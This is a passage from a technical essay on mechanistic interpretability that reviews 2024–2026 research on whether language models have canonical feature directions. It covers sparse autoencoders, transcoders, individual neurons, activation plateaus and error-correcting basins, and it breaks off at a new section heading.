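The next argument is a thought experiment that an interpretability researcher posted on an online forum. In it, a model represents a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional part of its residual stream. The 50 dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a particular mixture of them. Some parts of the network read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants, while others read the attribute directions, such as to infer that a furry animal may trigger allergies. The network may also use the "size" direction for houses and economies.

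The network then uses 1,050 features, all of them one-dimensional and approximately readable with an inner product. But no dictionary of the usual kind can display them all. A two-dimensional version shows why. Let size lie along (1, 0), furriness along (0, 1) and "bear" along (0.71, 0.71). When the model represents a bear, h = (0.71, 0.71), and the three readouts are 0.71, 0.71 and 1. Multiplying each direction by its readout and adding the results gives

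0.71(1, 0) + 0.71(0, 1) + 1(0.71, 0.71) = (1.41, 1.41)

which is twice the activation. The attributes alone already rebuild h, and so does "bear" alone. One could halve all the coefficients to make the sum come out right, but then none of them would equal the value that a later part of the network reads.

A dictionary of only attribute directions or only animal directions makes part of the network look simple and the rest look complicated. A circuit that looks up a fact about elephants has up to 50 inputs if the dictionary lists attributes. Switching to animals gives a circuit that reads size a thousand inputs, most of them small.

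Some who discussed the example thought that the attributes are the real features. They argued that a model with a genuine concept of elephants would have an extra direction for it, roughly perpendicular to all the attributes, because an elephant that is only its attributes can't be made tiny and pink and still be fully an elephant. The proposer replied that calling the attributes basic doesn't make the elephant circuits easier to find, and that the coordinates of the stream could equally be called basic, since every feature is also a mixture of those. To represent a tiny elephant, the model could add "tiny" to "elephant" and tolerate some interference between them.

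The conflict comes from requiring a dictionary's coefficients both to add up to the activation and to equal the values that later layers use, so no choice of sparsity penalty removes it.

However, the example doesn't establish claim 2 either. It contains a definite set of 1,050 directions, all of which downstream computation privileges, and thresholded readouts along them could make that set canonical. The example does rule out that these directions, with their readouts as coefficients, form a dictionary for the activations. The proposer suggested first decomposing the network's weights into simple circuits, then seeing which directions the circuits read and write. Nobody in the discussion showed that a real model stores animals in this way, but the proposer expected such cases to be common, because there is little reason for separate circuits to use the same set of features.

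### Features that are not single directions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need a plane or a larger subspace, rather than a single direction with a varying strength. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation and shift of its subspace splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. To look for such features, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstructions, and the months did the same in another's.

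Finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B was right on 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, so Engels and colleagues intervened on it. They moved the activation to the point on the circle for another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. Interventions at points inside and outside the circle suggested that the angle encodes the day.

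Reconstructing a circle of activations exactly determines only the plane the circle lies in. Adding an L1 sparsity penalty doesn't determine axes within that plane, because the penalty is lower for one latent that points straight at an activation than for a combination of two. An SAE can therefore lower the penalty by placing many latents around the circle, and their number depends on the dictionary size.

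There are only seven days, and Engels and colleagues found that activations for them cluster around seven points, so one could object that the seven directions towards them are special. But for phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activation moved towards Tuesday. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah treats this kind of continuity as a reason to see one multidimensional feature instead of several ordinary ones. Each point on the circle still defines a direction with a fixed meaning, but there are infinitely many such directions and none is privileged. Olah leaves open whether some smaller set of directions is an especially natural way to describe such a feature.

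More recent work extends the point to curved shapes that don't lie in a single plane. Shi and colleagues cite Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who report that a model manipulates a curved, low-dimensional surface in its activations during a counting task. They also cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who tested five SAE architectures on curved features in Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs' results levelled off only with far more latents than each feature had dimensions, so the SAEs covered each shape with many small pieces instead of finding a few directions that span it.

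For features like these, claim 2 is right about directions, but the network may still have its own units, such as planes or surfaces. It isn't clear how common such units are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and their definition of irreducibility depends on the statistics of the activations, not on what the network does with them. They also had to measure irreducibility by degree, because real features rarely meet the definition exactly.

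### Is the fitting method to blame?

The best support for the defenders' reply comes from data whose features are known. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated activations in 64 dimensions from 256 random feature directions. The average number of features active at once was at most about eight. In some settings, certain features could appear only alongside others, as in absorption. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty, and none recovered the full dictionary, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect.

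Across the settings, the typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest latent, and the latents were active at least ten times as often as the true features. Training one group for twice as long made almost no difference, and neither did the usual small-batch training, which Plascencia tried in 3,300 further runs.

In 20 of the 200 runs, the features were independent and far from Gaussian, and no two lay along the same line, so ICA's theorems apply and a large enough sample would determine all 256 directions. The data from these runs has a canonical dictionary, but the SAEs did not find it. An SAE's failure to find a canonical dictionary is therefore weak evidence that a network has no canonical features.

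The objective may be only part of the problem. In a simple case with two nested features, the dictionary that minimises the objective provably merges them, but none of Plascencia's SAEs merged a pair of features by the study's definition, so training apparently did not reach the minimum. Plascencia also used the plainest type of SAE, and newer types might do better. The data was also harder than that of Chanin and colleagues, which had only four features and no superposition.

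But Plascencia could call the SAEs wrong only because the true features were known in advance. Nobody has a list of true features for a language model, and even the features that generated the data might not be the right standard. Shi and colleagues note that a network may itself merge features that often occur together. An SAE that also merged them would describe the network correctly, even though its features differed from those that generated the data.

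To say that an SAE picked the wrong dictionary for GPT-2, defenders of a canonical dictionary therefore need a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the SAE. Sparsity is a doubtful standard because it is an assumption about the activations, and in the absorption example it favours the wrong dictionary if later neurons read along w₁ and w₂. A better standard is what later layers read. It can distinguish the two dictionaries in that example and may do so for GPT-2's name task. In the animals example, it would show that both sets of features belong to the network.

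## The case that a network's own neurons are the canonical directions

A network's weights specify each neuron's read and write directions, which gives researchers a standard of correctness that does not depend on a sparse autoencoder. Researchers largely stopped using neurons as units of analysis because many fire on unrelated inputs, but several groups returned to them in 2026.

### Axes in the hidden layer, directions in the stream

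Neurons are both coordinates and feature directions. Inside the hidden layer they are coordinates, and the nonlinearity fixes them because it acts on each one separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotated layer keeps a negative value that the original layer removes, and no change to the write matrix can correct this for every input.

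From the residual stream, the same neurons look like a dictionary. The layer adds

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

to the stream, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its write direction. With about four neurons per dimension, the write directions form an overcomplete set, and so do the read directions. Co-rotation turns both sets and changes none of the activations. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) writes out the algebra for the MLP in Llama models, with a rotation on the side that faces the stream and a separate change of basis in the hidden layer. The rotation can be arbitrary, but the hidden-layer change has to be a reordering if the layer is to compute the same function.

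Unlike an SAE's reconstruction, this sum is exact. But it reconstructs only what one layer adds, so a single layer's neurons are not a dictionary for h itself.

### Harmless changes and gated neurons

Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their weights, never changes the function the network computes. Whether we can also rescale them depends on the nonlinearity. Since ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for any positive c, we can multiply a ReLU neuron's read direction and bias by c, divide its write direction by c, and get the same function. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, lacks this property.

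SwiGLU is a common gated unit, whose two read directions are a gate direction g and an "up" direction u:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

SiLU(t) is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to zero when t is large and negative. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that the hidden layer still has a permutation symmetry, provided g, u and w are permuted in the same way.

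| Neuron | Harmless rescaling |
| --- | --- |
| ReLU | Read direction and bias by c > 0, write direction by 1/c |
| GELU | None |
| SwiGLU | u by any nonzero c, write direction by 1/c |

The gate direction can't be rescaled, because SiLU bends differently at different scales, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out. The constant for u can be negative, since *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) allows any invertible diagonal matrix there. We can therefore flip the signs of u and w together, so the choice of which activations of a neuron count as positive is arbitrary. Researchers often treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, or *poles*.

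A gated neuron doesn't respond most strongly along either of its read directions. Let g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), and compare stream vectors of the same length:

| h | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| (4.24, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 4.24) | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 8.6 |
| (3, −3) | −8.6 |
| (−3, −3) | 0.4 |

The response is greatest halfway between g and u, and most negative halfway between g and −u. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore uses the sum and difference of u and g as the neuron's two effective read directions. Doubling u and halving w leaves the neuron's output unchanged but tilts the sum towards u. Scaling g and u to the same length first would avoid this.

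So a SwiGLU layer also has canonical directions, in the sense that its weights determine each neuron's g, u and w up to order and scale. These directions may or may not be *feature* directions.

### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons are the units a network computes with, a small number of them should account for a simple behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the top k, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. The units they kept form a circuit, which is *faithful* if the difference remains after this replacement.

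Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output, the baseline in earlier studies. Both sets of numbers describe the same contribution to the stream, one before the write matrix and the other after it. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons do better because the nonlinearity privileges their axes. The comparison fits claim 1 well, since the output's coordinates are those of the stream.

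With a standard ranking method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. A different method, which treats the network's nonlinearities as linear around each input, removed this difference, and circuits of about 200 neurons were then almost perfectly faithful. So the earlier advantage of SAEs came partly from the choice of baseline and partly from the ranking method. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, but equal sparsity doesn't make them the better description.

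The same researchers traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. A single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions in their dataset.

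That is good evidence that some neurons have the roles their descriptions suggest, but weaker evidence about the other 234. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Dictionaries that rediscover neurons

A *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE, learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active latents at a time. If neurons were arbitrary mixtures of the true features, a transcoder's latents should differ from the neurons.

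To a large extent, the features that transcoders learn match individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They called a latent a *neuron feature* if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6–37% of the dictionary but 58–83% of all activations. Early layers had far fewer neuron features.

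They also compared how a layer and its transcoder respond to small changes in their input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two matrices of derivatives had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. With the neuron features alone, the similarity was also about 0.3, and with all the other latents alone it was about 0.05. But this measure favours neurons, because the layer's matrix is a sum of one term per neuron. A latent that merged two neurons with perpendicular directions would have a similarity of 0.71 with the pair's combined derivatives, even if the two neurons always fired together and merging them made sense.

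Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then examined the latents that appeared in both. In transcoders with 32,000 latents, 78% of these shared latents were neuron features, meaning they matched a single neuron by the paper's criterion. The share was 48% in the widest transcoders, which had a million latents.

The training objective doesn't force transcoders to copy neurons either. Initialising the read directions to those of the neurons raised the share of latents close to a neuron after training from 11% to 92%. These transcoders reached the same loss as ordinary ones, but faster. Two dictionaries can therefore reproduce the layer equally well even if one follows the neurons much more closely, as the sceptics argue. The case for preferring the one closer to the neurons has to rest on the weights.

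Transcoders also find features that single neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76% of them, the best transcoder latent fired on the phrase in its strongest example, while for neurons the figure was close to zero. A probe on neuron activations detected the phrases almost perfectly, so the activations contained the information even though no single neuron specialised in it. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated meanings were active. The transcoder combined small groups of neurons into latents for "red" alone. The researchers are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

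### How many neurons a token needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a network's activity matters. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

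In late November, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with measurements on 23 open models, 17 of them ordinary ("dense") models without experts. The reply fixes the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measures how many neurons each model must keep per token. Larger models need a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed goes up:

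| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The reply also qualifies the original figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, the one that runs on every token. If its neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated this check on the Qwen model, where routing depends much less on the token.

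These counts are a problem for anyone who hopes to read a whole forward pass neuron by neuron. They are a much weaker objection to neurons as canonical directions, because a larger model may do more on each token. The fixed budget also exaggerates the trend somewhat, since larger models have a lower loss, and 2.9% of that loss is a stricter limit.

The agreement circuit needed only 200 neurons because they had to preserve just the choice between two verb forms, with the rest of the network held at its average activity. The 286,000 neurons in Gemma 3 27B have to preserve nearly everything the model predicts, with the others switched off.

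Sparsity bears on whether the axes are special. In each layer of the Qwen model, the experts that handle a token have 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If we randomly rotated the 4,096 activations, the new coordinates would look roughly Gaussian, and the largest 320 would hold only about 38% of the vector's squared length. Discarding the other 62% in every layer would probably raise the loss by far more than 2.9%. So training seems to use the axes that the architecture provides, although it didn't have to.

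### What neurons respond to and what they write

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes the boldest version of the case. It estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier studies found neurons far less interpretable. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

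Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mess to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture, although each step was a natural extension of the last.

The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata says, because neurons respond weakly to loosely related things. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone has to decide whether those count as one job. Shabalin and Piotrowski, using an automated test, also found that the result depends on whether weak activations are included. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but noticeably less interpretable over the full range.

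Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, so that they could rely less on what the triggering texts have in common. They then grouped the neuron's activations into *modes*, each with its own computational role. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given only a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, though this task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

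Results like these need a comparison with directions that nobody thinks are special, and Tigges and colleagues include random directions among their baselines. Without such a comparison, high interpretability scores can be misleading. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights received automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained models.

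*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) interprets neurons' write directions with a Jacobian lens, which relates a direction in the residual stream to the tokens it promotes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, although its inputs alone make it look like a textbook case of polysemanticity.

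Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. This does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions, for instance through its two poles.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This means the layers of one network agree on their directions. Co-rotation preserves this agreement, so the result isn't evidence for a canonical coordinate basis.

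A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), treated each neuron as a steering vector that switches on only in certain contexts. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, they beat keyword search but usually did worse than trained classifiers. The write directions therefore did relatively better in practice, although the theory of thresholds supports read directions more firmly.

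### Fixed, interpretable, or a unit of computation

The neuron directions in a transformer with random weights are as fixed as those in a trained one, because the nonlinearity acts on the same axes and rotating the hidden layer would change the function of either network. But the random network's neurons have learned nothing, so the architectural argument shows only that neuron directions are canonical. Evidence that they mean anything has to come from trained models.

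Conversely, a direction can be interpretable even if the architecture doesn't determine it. The transcoder's latents for "red" are easier to understand than any of the neurons they combine. Whether the model also computes with these latents depends on whether later components use the combination as a single variable.

The third property, being the unit of computation, is the hardest to establish, because a computation may need several neurons even when each is easy to describe. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a finding by Feucht and colleagues (2026) that addition in Llama 3.1 8B relies on 28 neurons in one layer, which write into a shared low-dimensional subspace. In transcoders, the latents matching these neurons matter most, and removing their contributions cut accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The experiment doesn't settle whether the units here are the 28 neurons or the subspace.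 Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

How often this happens depends partly on whether MLP layers compute with more features than they have neurons, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that well-trained models at or near full capacity use superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that compression is needed much more in the stream. Linsefors also cites results from a method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts, which found fewer active parts than neurons in the MLP layers.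 If Linsefors is right, a layer's neurons could be a complete list of what that layer computes, even though their write directions overlap in the stream.

Most of the evidence also concerns strong activations, and much of it comes from ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish, or patterns the model must learn from the prompt. This matters more for the third property than for the second. A description that fits a neuron's usual triggers can be accurate and useful, but if the neuron is a unit of computation, its role should also help predict what the model does on inputs unlike those used to write the description.

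## Do networks respond differently to feature directions than to mixtures of them?

Networks that clean up interference between features should be more sensitive to feature directions than to mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction on language models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

### Activation plateaus

Suppose two prompts differ only in their last token. A researcher can take an early activation from one prompt, move it gradually towards the matching activation from the other, and run the rest of the model at each step. Often the output hardly changes at first, then switches abruptly to what the other prompt would give, then hardly changes again. The flat stretches are called *activation plateaus*.

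In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) investigated what causes the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus were flatter and the switch was sharper when more layers separated the change from the measurement. Freezing the outputs of the MLP layers removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus. These results fit the argument from thresholds, since the MLP layers contain the nonlinearities that act on individual directions.

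A plateau alone doesn't make any direction privileged, because a network could be equally insensitive to small changes in every direction. The test therefore has to measure how far activations can be moved in each direction before the later layers respond.

### Measuring the shape

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took an activation a from layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and rotated it by an angle α towards a direction u, without changing its length:

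a(α) = cos(α)·a + sin(α)·|a|·u

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to a. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the stream had moved at the second-to-last layer. They repeated this for 30 activations from short pieces of web text and took the median. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest α at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they found the largest response to each direction alone and set the threshold at half the smaller of the two, so that both directions would reach it.

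To compare two directions with their mixtures, they made the directions perpendicular to each other and combined them:

u(φ) = cos(φ)·u₁ + sin(φ)·u₂

At φ = 45° the mixture is equal. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions and α(φ) is that of the mixture, the curve they fitted is

(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This is a *superellipse*. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ cancels any difference in sensitivity between the pure directions, so the exponent p depends only on how the mixtures compare with them. In these rescaled units, the curve is a circle at p = 2 and approaches a square as p grows. An equal mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure direction does. That factor is 1 at p = 2, about 1.06 at p = 2.4, and 1.41 in the limit of large p, where each direction has its own threshold.

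For a pair of directions representing wealth and gender, the fit gave p = 2.40.

### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

The fitted curve comes from a model in which the later layers' response to a push v depends on

w₁|f₁·v|^p + … + wₙ|fₙ·v|^p

where each fᵢ is a unit feature direction and wᵢ is the network's sensitivity to it. At p = 2 this is a quadratic form, vᵀAv, and however many features contribute to the matrix A, it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, each with its own perpendicular axis. Take any two of these axes. If the response is stronger along one of them, every mixture beats the weaker one. If the responses are equal, every mixture does just as well. So the two pure directions can never both beat their mixtures, which is the same weakness that made quadratic neurons uninformative about their read directions.

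With a larger exponent, this can happen for far more than d directions. Suppose 10,000 equally weighted features are spread over a stream of width 1,000 so evenly that the sum is 10 in every direction at p = 2. If the overlaps between features are roughly Gaussian, the sum for a push of length 1 is about:

| p | Along one feature | Along an equal mixture of two | Along a random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
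| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

At p = 3, the network responds almost three times as strongly to each of the 10,000 features as to a random direction.

### Exponents in language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured p for three kinds of candidate feature direction:

- *Contrastive directions*, the average difference between activations for matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They used 33 of these, for concepts, natural languages and programming languages.
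- The decoder columns of the SAE latents that were most active on web text.
- Directions found by MELBO, a method that searches without labels for the pushes that most affect later layers.

They also used three controls: principal components, random directions, and *random differences*. A random difference is built like a contrastive direction, but from 30 randomly paired activations that share no concept. It is the strictest control because it has the statistics of real activations.

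| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Extra push for an equal mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

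The last column, calculated from the formula above, shows that the effect is small even for contrastive directions. The intervals for contrastive directions and SAE latents don't overlap with any of the three controls. The MELBO interval overlaps with all three, so that result is much weaker.

The contrastive result held in other models and settings. The exponent was also above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It stayed above 2, with means between 2.24 and 2.63, when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the measure of the response or the source of the text.

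They also tilted each contrastive direction gradually towards a random one, and p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. This is the right kind of test for claim 2 because it rotates the candidate directions without changing the network. Co-rotation would leave every exponent unchanged, because p depends only on lengths and angles.

Finally, they applied the method to a small network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons (1,024). The exponent p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions, and it again fell towards 2 as the direction turned away from them. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, much like the contrastive directions in language models. The researchers therefore suspect that a language model's true features have a higher exponent than any they measured.

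The toy model is an easier case than a residual stream, though, because its features are the coordinate axes of its input. The features are therefore perpendicular where the researchers perturb them, and share only the neurons. This means the toy model can't show how well the method works when the candidate directions overlap.

### Other explanations for the exponent

A network without superposition would also produce an exponent above 2 if it had 33 perpendicular features and a separate threshold for each. The study tested only 33 contrastive directions, in a stream with thousands of dimensions. I think the result is good evidence that later layers privilege something close to these directions, but only indirect evidence that they privilege more directions than there are dimensions.

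Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim hoped to find features by searching for directions with the highest exponent p, but in preliminary experiments the search turned up directions that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that p > 2 seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

The fit also leaves out a possible cross term. Suppose the later layers were purely linear, but the effects of u₁ and u₂ on them pointed slightly against each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.11. An equal mixture would then partly cancel itself and need a push 6% larger, so the fitted exponent would be about 2.4. The mixing angle runs only from 0° to 90°, so both directions always have positive weights in a mixture. Reversing the sign of one direction would be a simple check, because the linear network would then give an exponent of about 1.7, while separate thresholds would still give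 more than 2. I see no obvious reason why the effects of contrastive directions should usually oppose each other, so I doubt that this explains the whole result.

A more serious alternative, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise themselves, is that the network protects regions of activation space rather than directions. Activations from ordinary text may lie near a lower-dimensional surface, and later layers may pull stray activations back to it.

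Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues offer evidence for something similar in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026). They moved along a circle through two activations and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. They found a stretch of rapid change between activations from real text, as if each activation sat in its own basin with a ridge between them. Pairs of synthetic activations, even ones with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, generally shared a basin. The height of the ridge distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUC of at least 0.938 in every model tested.

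Some of these basins line up with known directions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the refusal direction, one for refusing and one for complying. Pushing the activation into the refusal basin at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

Basins could explain the exponents without any readout of feature directions. A contrastive direction averages at least 30 differences that share a concept, so it points towards a region where real activations lie, while a random difference averages 30 unrelated ones and doesn't point towards any particular region. Later layers might respond sooner to a contrastive direction because it leads to a neighbouring basin. If so, p should be lower for pairs of concepts that often occur together in text, since their mixture also leads to real activations. On the threshold account, how often the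 concepts occur together should matter much less.

Even then, the candidates would differ from the controls, but their privilege would come from where real activations lie rather than from a fixed set of readouts.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Another way to test whether a dictionary's directions matter is to replace them with arbitrary ones and see what gets worse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with the decoder frozen at its random starting values, and others with the encoder frozen instead. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder columns could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

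The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary SAEs on every test. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs, and its latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. It matched or beat them at editing one fact about a subject while preserving others.

This is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because a soft-frozen column isn't really random. With a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction, it can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature direction perpendicular to that one. In Gemma 2 2B's stream, which has a width of 2,304, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

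Freezing the decoder completely did more harm. Explained variance fell to 58%, and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But when Korznikov and colleagues used single latents to predict properties such as sentiment, a frozen decoder matched an ordinary SAE, at 0.70. They attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any given concept by chance. Another possible reason is that prediction depends on the encoder's read directions, which could still be learned, whereas editing writes to the stream along the decoder's columns, which were frozen.

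Makelov and colleagues had already tried a frozen decoder on GPT-2's name task, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Their test allows only a few changes per edit, because changing enough random vectors can produce almost any edit. SAEs trained on the task's sentences did much worse with frozen decoders than with learned ones, but about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on general web text. Those ordinary SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect, while dictionaries built from labelled sentences needed only a single swap.

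So the directions in a dictionary matter for precise control, but many common scores barely depend on them. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on SAEs. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four types of SAE they tried explained about 71% of the variance while recovering only 7–9% of the features.

The exponent would probably be better than those scores for detecting a frozen decoder. The frozen decoder's columns are random directions, and in Gemma-2-9B random directions had an average exponent of 2.03, compared with 2.28 for a trained SAE's most active latents.

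### Transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues randomized the network rather than the dictionary. They took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The random and trained models had similar interpretability scores, and the scores were closest for the larger models.

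The scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random input vector. So a consistent vector for each token is enough to produce latents that look interpretable. This agrees with sparse coding theory, since each position contains one token out of a large vocabulary and a random network can preserve this sparse structure. Activation statistics may single out directions for tokens even when the network has learned nothing.

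One remaining difference was that in trained models, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues take this as a rough sign that only trained models develop more abstract features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's controls vary the direction but always use a trained network. Measuring the exponent p for the SAE latents of an untrained network would show whether the preference for pure directions is learned. I expect p to be near 2 there, because Shinkle and Heimersheim mention earlier findings that plateaus sharpen during training.

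### Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens

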